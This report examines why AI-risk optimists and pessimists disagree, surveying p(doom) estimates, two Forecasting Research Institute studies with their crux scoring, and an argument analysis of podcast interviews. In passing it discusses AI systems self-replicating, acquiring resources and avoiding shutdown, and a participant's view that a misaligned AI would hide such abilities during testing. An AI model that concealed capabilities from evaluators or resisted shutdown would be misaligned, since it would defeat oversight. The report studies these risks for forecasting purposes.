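# Can AI optimists and pessimists settle their disagreement by argument, and should each assume a 50 percent chance of being wrong?

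## What do AI optimists and pessimists disagree about?

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), people who worry about this usually fear that someone will turn a very powerful AI into a weapon or that humans will lose control of it. Many of them estimate the probability of catastrophe, which the industry nicknames p(doom), for "probability of doom". In this report, an optimist gives catastrophe a low probability and a pessimist gives it a high one. The terms don't refer to how capable the person expects AI to become.

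AI optimists and pessimists disagree sharply about whether AI threatens humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for many years, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of AI wiping out humanity nonsense (Euronews, *Doomers vs boosters*, 2026). The disagreement reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He put the odds at ">10% within the next decade" (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

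### The range of estimates

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Scribner and Shendruk, 2026) collects figures that well-known people have given. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explained a much higher number than Hubinger's in an essay for *TIME*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Group forecasts are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's answers with those of four leading AI models.

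| Who | Probability | Of what | By when | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | over 95% | human extinction | no date | listed September 2026, Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | no date | October 2026, Irving |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | human extinction | next few decades | September 2025, Forecasting Research Institute |
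| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | "doom" | no date | August 2026, Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | September 2026, Harford |
| Expert panel (median) | 2%; 5% | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2050; 2100 | May–June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models (median) | 6%; 12.3% | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 2050; 2100 | September 2026, Forecasting Research Institute |

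The gap is real, but the percentages in the column don't all estimate the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no timeframe, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader catastrophe. Figures also change as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25 percent as a chance of extinction, whereas Scribner reports his estimate as 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which removes more than half of the decade. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in the same month of a "meaningful risk" in the very near term. Chivers (2026) covers his warning in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but quotes him on an irreversible loss of control, which people might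 survive.

Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which event they are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and 2 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. A different group of experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI would do something "catastrophic", such as causing a million deaths, in the next five years, as International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported. The institute's panel gave 0.3 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. Because that is a far larger catastrophe, much of the apparent disagreement between the 20 and 0.3 percent estimates comes from the difference in the events.

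Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard talk before it began, and the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. The question was worded slightly differently, and people who attend a talk about extinction are presumably more worried than most. Selection may also explain a finding in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Reading that research may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read it.

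Some critics would stop using these numbers altogether. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured anything and there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Hinton, who gives such a number when asked, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". This is a good reason not to treat a famous person's 20 percent like a weather forecast, but a weaker reason to stop asking for estimates. Someone who says 95 percent and someone who says 1 percent believe different things and would probably support different policies, and it is easier to see that from their numbers than from the word "risky".

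### More than two sides

Optimists and pessimists disagree about more than how capable AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to imagine rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, five times the 2 percent given for slow progress. So someone can agree with the pessimists about capability and still think there is about a 90 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. Irving, who puts the risk at 50 percent, and Yudkowsky, who puts it at over 95 percent, must disagree with that person about something else.

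Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a third position, with its own account of the disagreement, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart people's views on two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the inertia of organisations. One corner contains people who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. They include many heads of AI companies and, to the researchers' surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the growth of capabilities. The opposite corner contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

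Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, a believer in superintelligence predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and a doubter replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing itself could go faster. On risk, they regard alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) as one defence among many, and they call society's resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is not meant to belittle AI, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

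People in this camp are hard to classify as optimists or pessimists. They already expect AI to improve fast, so proof that it is doing so would not make them much more alarmed. They also don't offer a p(doom) to compare with anyone else's. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge that would make their hunches more credible than other people's. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, goes further and describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" are still useful for describing how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, but they describe a whole outlook poorly.

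### Credence, prior, update and crux

A few terms from probability theory and forecasting make the dispute easier to follow. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. Their prior is their credence before considering a piece of evidence, their posterior is their credence afterwards, and an update is the change between the two. A crux is a question whose answer would change the person's view of the disputed claim.

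The mathematician Timothy Gowers supplies a candidate for a crux. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls relying in early 2025 on the argument that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants in the first place. Imagine someone, call her Ana, who finds this important. She thinks it a toss-up whether AI systems will come to have goals of their own. If they do, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 18 percent, and if they do not, at 2 percent. Her credence in catastrophe is therefore

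0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 2% = 10%.

Ana then reads about experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody gave them, and she raises the chance of AI having its own goals from 50 to 75 percent. Her estimate rises from a prior of 10 percent to a posterior of 0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 2% = 14%, an update of four percentage points. The question about goals is a crux for Ana because a definite answer would move her estimate to 18 percent if AI has its own goals, or to 2 percent if it doesn't.

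Now suppose Ana is arguing with Ben, whose main fear is that people will use AI to make weapons. His estimate is 60 percent if AI systems have goals of their own and 58 percent if they do not. The question of goals is therefore a crux for Ana but not for Ben, and they could settle it completely and still be more than 40 points apart.

### What "resolved" could mean

People who hope to resolve the dispute may be hoping for any of three outcomes.

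- **Convergence**: the gap between the two sides' forecasts narrows. An optimist at 2 percent and a pessimist at 50 percent who both move to 10 have converged.
- **Accuracy**: the forecasts get closer to what the evidence supports, and score better once events are in.
- **Mutual understanding**: each side can state the other's case in terms the other would accept, and can name what would change its own mind.

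Any of the three can happen without the others. Two people may converge because they are tired or polite, or because they have read the same bad article, and one of them may have given up a better forecast for a worse one. Accuracy is the most valuable of the three and the hardest to check. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for testing expert predictions, has forecasters tie a prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waits. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die. Forecasters can also be asked about smaller harms, which people would survive to measure. Harford thinks those may tell us something about the larger risks. How much they tell us is uncertain, because a forecaster could be very good at predicting cyberattacks and still be useless at predicting extinction.

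Optimists and pessimists can understand each other without fully agreeing, but it takes more work. Gowers describes the debate as having layers, starting with the objections that occur to a newcomer, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 Gowers and Yudkowsky recorded a three-hour conversation that was never released. Gowers suspects this was largely because his arguments came from the first layer and didn't interest Yudkowsky. Two people who both knew the later layers might still give very different probabilities, but they would know which step they disagreed on.

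The next sections examine the dispute under each of the three meanings, starting with a 2022 forecasting tournament and a 2023 collaboration meant to bring the two sides together.

### Three statements about 50 percent

The number 50 turns up in this debate in several roles, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Irving believes there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which everyone dies. Irving doesn't claim the figure is precise and says it reflects the fact that several of the most basic debates about AI remain open, but still concludes from it that AI development should be paused now.

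A 50 percent chance of being wrong describes a person's confidence in their own judgement, not the probability of catastrophe. Philosophers arrive at the figure by considering disagreement with someone equally reliable. Its effect on a forecast depends on what would be right if the forecaster were wrong. Suppose an optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent meets a pessimist who puts it at 50 percent, and thinks they are equally likely to have read the evidence correctly. Giving the two estimates equal weight yields 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26%. If the other person had said 10 percent, the result would have been 6 percent. The same method can also lower an estimate. A pessimist at 90 percent who gave equal weight to the optimist's 2 percent would come down to 46 percent.

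"I begin every dispute at 50 percent" is a rule for choosing priors that leads to contradictions. Someone who starts at 50 percent on an AI catastrophe by 2050, and also at 50 percent on one by 2100, has left no chance of its happening in between. If they also start at 50 percent on the years in between, they contradict themselves. The rule also ignores whatever the person knew before the argument began. A stranger's claim that AI will kill everyone next Tuesday would start a dispute, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to put the chance at 50 percent.

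## What happened when the two sides argued for months?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with very different estimates of AI risk, given them time and reasons to argue, and tracked their forecasts. In the 2022 study, four months of discussion left the forecasts almost unchanged. In the 2023 study, the gap between the two sides shrank by about a fifth, but several participants attributed their change of mind to the news rather than to the other side's arguments.

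### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or in other possible threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a few years. Over several stages, both groups gave probabilities for short-range and long-range threats and explained their reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts, though rewarding accuracy only works for questions that resolve fairly soon.

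Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views". The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, their figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Experts also gave higher numbers than superforecasters for the other threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

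The groups often agreed about developments in the near future. Even where they differed, the gap was sometimes modest. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030 (AI systems reached that standard in 2025). So the experts' greater worry didn't come simply from expecting much faster progress over the next few years.

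Critics doubted that the tournament had given the arguments a fair chance. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird, another blogger, wrote that team members commented less as the months went by. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time for AI might still have persuaded each other.

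### A smaller and longer argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and one main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, with methods and tests agreed in advance. Eleven participants were classed as "sceptics" and eleven as "concerned".

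All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The organisers expected each of them to give catastrophe more than a 10 percent chance, but three gave it 10 percent or less.

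The way participants were recruited limits what the results can show about other people. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also suggested the first candidates for the concerned group, and the organisers then looked for more among AI safety researchers and research groups such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. People from one professional network may have learned their views from the same essays and from each other, so their 11 opinions are probably less independent than they look. The sceptics had already been through the tournament, and anyone whose forecast had risen above 1 percent there didn't qualify, so the organisers had selected people who remained unconvinced after months of discussion.

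The participants' main task was to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An event counted only if it caused human extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. The two groups then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google's AI laboratory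 DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' median estimates fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Almost all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so the results don't clearly show that they became more worried.

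The concerned group's median fell only because one participant lowered their forecast. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, and the participant in that position moved from 25 to 20 percent. They did so because influential people had started taking AI risk more seriously than the participant expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react.

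Two others in the concerned group gave the policy response as their reason, including one who halved an estimate of 60 percent. Only two of the six described something closer to persuasion or new evidence about the risk itself, and neither accepted the sceptics' whole case. One went from 65 to 55 percent, moving some probability to futures in which AI takes over without promptly killing everyone, after forum discussions and the forecasting exercises drew attention to them. The other went from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after finding that *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record of wiping out other human species than they had thought.

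The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news in those two months without joining the argument, so it's impossible to say how much the medians would have moved anyway. The participants' own explanations are the best evidence available, but people don't always know why they changed their minds.

A few sceptics changed their forecasts with little or no new evidence about AI. One doubled theirs to 0.02 percent because most of the other participants' forecasts were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. Another had said on a call that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that this meant their current forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten. Neither change did much to close the gap between the two sides, because both forecasts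 were still tiny.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap but not most of it. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1 percent and the median concerned participant said 32 percent. The sceptics thought this far more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, but the concerned group's estimate was still 32 times theirs. The sceptics' lower estimates therefore didn't merely reflect an expectation that a few people would survive in remote places.

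Modest changes of mind are common in projects of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had changed. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why these particular people still disagreed.

### Hypothesis 1: they hadn't understood each other

Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, so they had time to engage with the arguments. But the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for only 31. The organisers had asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour up to that limit. Sceptics had extra reading and expert sessions, and they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study therefore gives better evidence that sceptics can study the case for concern at length without being persuaded than that concerned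 people can do the same with the sceptical case.

In a final survey, the organisers tested how well the two sides understood each other by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' summaries mostly matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants saw rapid progress, an unsolved technical problem in controlling AI, and commercial pressure to be careless.

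The first argument on the concerned group's own list was that human survival would require many things to go right, several of them unlikely. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case leaves this argument out. The omission is serious because the argument has the same form as the sceptics' own favourite, which is that extinction would require many steps. The sceptics also gave more prominence than the concerned group did to the precautionary argument that a disaster this bad deserves great caution even if it is unlikely. That is a good argument for safety policy, but it doesn't show that the disaster is likely.

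Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied with the sceptics and three weren't. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against the first hypothesis as "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The study makes it hard to believe that the two sides disagreed because they had never heard each other's arguments, but a person can list an argument without seeing why the other side finds it convincing.

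### Hypothesis 2: they expected different things by 2030

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, they could wait to find out who was right. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked for forecasts that took about ten minutes each. Four questions got more careful forecasts, which took about an hour each.

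#### Scoring a crux

A good crux is a question that could plausibly go either way and whose answer would substantially change a person's credence in catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two requirements in a score called the value of information. To calculate it for each crux, they needed the person's current credence in catastrophe, the probability they gave to a "yes" answer, and what their credence would be after a "yes".

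Imagine someone called Carla whose credence in catastrophe is 20 percent. She gives some event a 30 percent chance of happening by 2030, and if it happens her credence will rise to 30 percent. As in the earlier example of Ana, the weighted average of her two possible credences has to equal her present one. (If she expected to become more worried on average, she ought to be more worried now.) So after a "no" her credence will be

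(20% − 0.3 × 30%) ÷ 0.7 = 15.7%.

The next step is to measure how big each change is. The study used a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change from an old credence *p* to a new credence *q*, it is

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

This comes from a common way of marking forecasts, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. D is the improvement in the mark that Carla should expect from forecasting *q* instead of *p*, if *q* is the right credence for her to have. With logarithms to base 10, her rise from 20 to 30 percent scores 0.0122 and her fall from 20 to 15.7 percent scores 0.0026. The value of the crux is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

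0.3 × 0.0122 + 0.7 × 0.0026 = 0.0055.

That number means little on its own, so the researchers compared it with the value of a perfect crystal ball, which would tell Carla for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For someone at 20 percent the crystal ball is worth

0.2 × log(1 ÷ 0.2) + 0.8 × log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.217.

Carla's crux is worth about 2.5 percent of that, even though the answer would move her by ten points in one direction or about four in the other. The crux would still have ranked second on the concerned group's list of questions resolving by 2030.

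The researchers chose a logarithmic score because many sceptics gave very small probabilities. A change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the estimated risk, and they thought it often mattered more than a change from 15 to 18 percent. A score in percentage points would have made nearly everything the sceptics might learn look trivial.

#### What would change their minds

Some popular cruxes scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. A crux scores zero whenever its answer would not change the forecast. For example, in the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15 percent chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. Eve put the chance of catastrophe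 at 3 percent and would not have changed that forecast if the attacks had happened.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates of the chance of catastrophe had halved. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that something important must have happened if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, rather than planning to copy their friends.

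The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate if the alignment researchers had become less worried. A sceptic with the alias Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Finding out whether the researchers had become less worried would therefore probably push the sides further apart. For example, Riley, a concerned participant, was at 30 percent, and Claire, a sceptic, was at 0.0000001 percent. If the researchers' estimates halved, Riley would drop to 15 percent. But Riley thought this only 20 percent likely, and would rise to 33.8 percent if it didn't happen, while Claire wouldn't move in either case.

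#### Why the best crux closed only 5 percent of the gap

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent.

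The researchers calculated how much each crux would narrow the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. On the METR question, the median pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of "yes" on the METR question | 15% | 31.5% | |
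| Credence after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Credence after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it by only 3.5 points, to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's estimates of the chance of a "yes" into a single figure of 22 percent, which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35 percent, or 1.2 points by the report's conversion.

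This was a small result for 250 ideas, but there are good reasons why a single question couldn't do much better. A sceptic at 0.1 percent must expect most news to leave their estimate about where it is. They can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever rising above 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Also, seven years of news can reveal only so much about the seventy that follow.

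The problem was made worse by the participants' disagreement about what events would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary case in which a crux works almost perfectly. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent, but both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will come, so by 2030 they will agree about extinction. Blake and Yael, by contrast, would still be 30 points apart even if they both saw METR's announcement.

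The concerned group disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Most of those who expected a large change would become more worried, but a participant with the alias Ume would go from 60 percent down to 3. Ume reasoned that a misaligned AI with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so a successful demonstration would probably mean that the AI was aligned. Among sceptics, Kim would go from 0.02 to 5 percent and wrote that an "AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing". The question would be expected to remove only 5 percent of the disagreement for the median pair, but 23 percent for Riley and another sceptic, Flint.

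The score also covers only one question at a time. Nobody said what they would believe if METR found dangerous abilities *and* AI started improving itself *and* an AI swung an election. Several such events together might persuade a sceptic when one wouldn't. But adding up the scores wouldn't give their combined effect, because the events are related and a sceptic who had seen one would often learn less from the next.

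All these scores rest on people's guesses about how they would react to future events, and there is some reason to distrust those guesses. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters in which AI kills large numbers of people or does enormous damage. The median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37 percent in the ten-minute version, but lowered it to 17 percent in the hour-long version. Concerned participants also said that certain new policies would change their forecasts little, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of policy news during the project. Real events may therefore change people's forecasts much more than their answers suggest, or in a different direction.

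The ranking of questions is also uncertain. To see how much it depended on who took part, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions usually stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. The general finding that no single question closed much of the gap is more reliable than the exact order.

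### Hypothesis 3: they expected different things after 2030

One participant suggested a survey about the more distant future, and it produced the most surprising agreement in the project. It covered a group of bad outcomes: AI causes human extinction, cuts the population by more than half, or drives human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median answers were as follows.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
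|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to almost 40 percent rather than 30 because medians of separate questions don't have to add up.)

Both groups thought AI had a substantial chance of doing terrible harm eventually. The concerned group expected it this century if at all, whereas the sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium. Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work, an important step towards such harm. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant at 88 percent.

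They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected a long period in which AI still needed people for some tasks, lacked the physical abilities to match its mental ones, or went unused because it cost too much or society decided against it. Some participants didn't think this change would necessarily be bad, so the dates aren't predictions of a catastrophe.

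The 30 and 40 percent figures measure agreement that already existed, not agreement produced by the arguments, since nobody had asked the question at the start. They also combine outcomes on which the two groups disagreed, so people with similar totals may fear different things in different centuries. The concerned group's median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12 percent, while the sceptics' was 0.02 percent. The sceptics were more pessimistic about people using AI to make life miserable by 2100, for example through a surveillance state, at 4 percent against 2. Forecasts for 3023 are also even harder to check than those for 2100.

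Even so, many sceptics in the survey considered their own forecasts worryingly high, so they were not simply people who think AI will never amount to much. One argued that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. If many sceptics think this way, the two sides may agree more about policy than about the forecasts.

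### Hypothesis 4: they disagreed about more than AI

The last hypothesis was that the dispute about AI comes from broader differences in how people think about the future. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about what will happen. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and they were more willing to follow an argument through several steps without direct evidence for each.

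Rosenberg and colleagues based this finding on forum posts, calls and surveys rather than a separate test, and it is the least secure of their four findings. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a preference for theory counts as a worldview only if people show it on other subjects too. If members of the concerned group reason from theory about AI but from track records about everything else, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The researchers list this among the questions they want to study next.

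Another commenter offered a more charitable explanation. AI has never wiped anyone out, so a sceptic only needs to point to history. Anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, which takes some theory. On this view, the concerned group argues the way they do because of the position they are defending, so their style of argument is weak evidence of how they think in general.

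A third commenter accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned group much. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that if one fails to persuade a group of smart people chosen for their forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. The commenter also said that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, since it would make them some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent without losing much.

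The sceptics' forecasting record is a good reason for the concerned group to take them seriously, but how good a reason depends on how far that record carries over to long-run questions about AI. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. Assuming that the world will stay roughly the same often works well on such questions, but it would fail badly in the one case the concerned group is worried about. Several of the concerned participants also had strong records on short-run questions.

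### Were they looking for the truth?

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of the 2022 result. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who patiently collected clues about the distant future and updated on each one. It is less puzzling if they had limited time, attention and willingness to question themselves, which economists call bounded rationality. Such people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong.

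Two findings from the tournament fit this explanation. Participants with the strongest views on AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, where any mistakes would soon be obvious. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were, which suggests they thought their own view was more common than it was.

The first finding has an innocent explanation, however. Someone who believes that today's AI is fairly safe and that much more capable AI will be deadly should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding shows that people misjudged one another, but someone whose colleagues are all worried could easily make that mistake without ignoring any evidence about AI.

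The explanation should also apply to both sides. A superforecaster who says 0.1 percent gets no more feedback on a forecast for 2100 than a researcher who says 25 percent, and is even less likely to be embarrassed, because no one would survive human extinction to point out the mistake. But both findings concern the people who were most worried, so they don't show whether the superforecasters were any more open to evidence against their own view.

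Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another reason why their participants changed their forecasts so little: they began with different priors and then received very little new evidence about AI. Eight weeks of reading comments can teach people what their opponents think without teaching them much about what AI will do. If a participant's forecast stays at 0.1 percent, researchers can't tell from the number alone whether that person ignored the other side's case or read it carefully and found it weak. To show that participants were protecting their beliefs, researchers would need to know which arguments they looked up, which they skipped, and whether they judged equally good evidence more harshly when it went against them.

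## Where do their arguments part?

A forecast shows how worried someone is, but not which step of the other side's argument they reject. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for those steps in the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and company heads. It finds that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly over what AI will do and what would follow from it, and less over present facts or values.

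### Taking the arguments apart

The researchers used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. They also added premises that the guest seemed to assume but didn't state. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models sorted the premises into five types.

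| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: one thing brings about or prevents another | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: something is or was the case | Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
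| Evaluative: something is good or bad | Replacing human company with AI is undesirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional: what a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

To find the disagreements, the models paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker. They classified 82 percent of the resulting 9,182 pairs as inconsistent, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. They then searched for the premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

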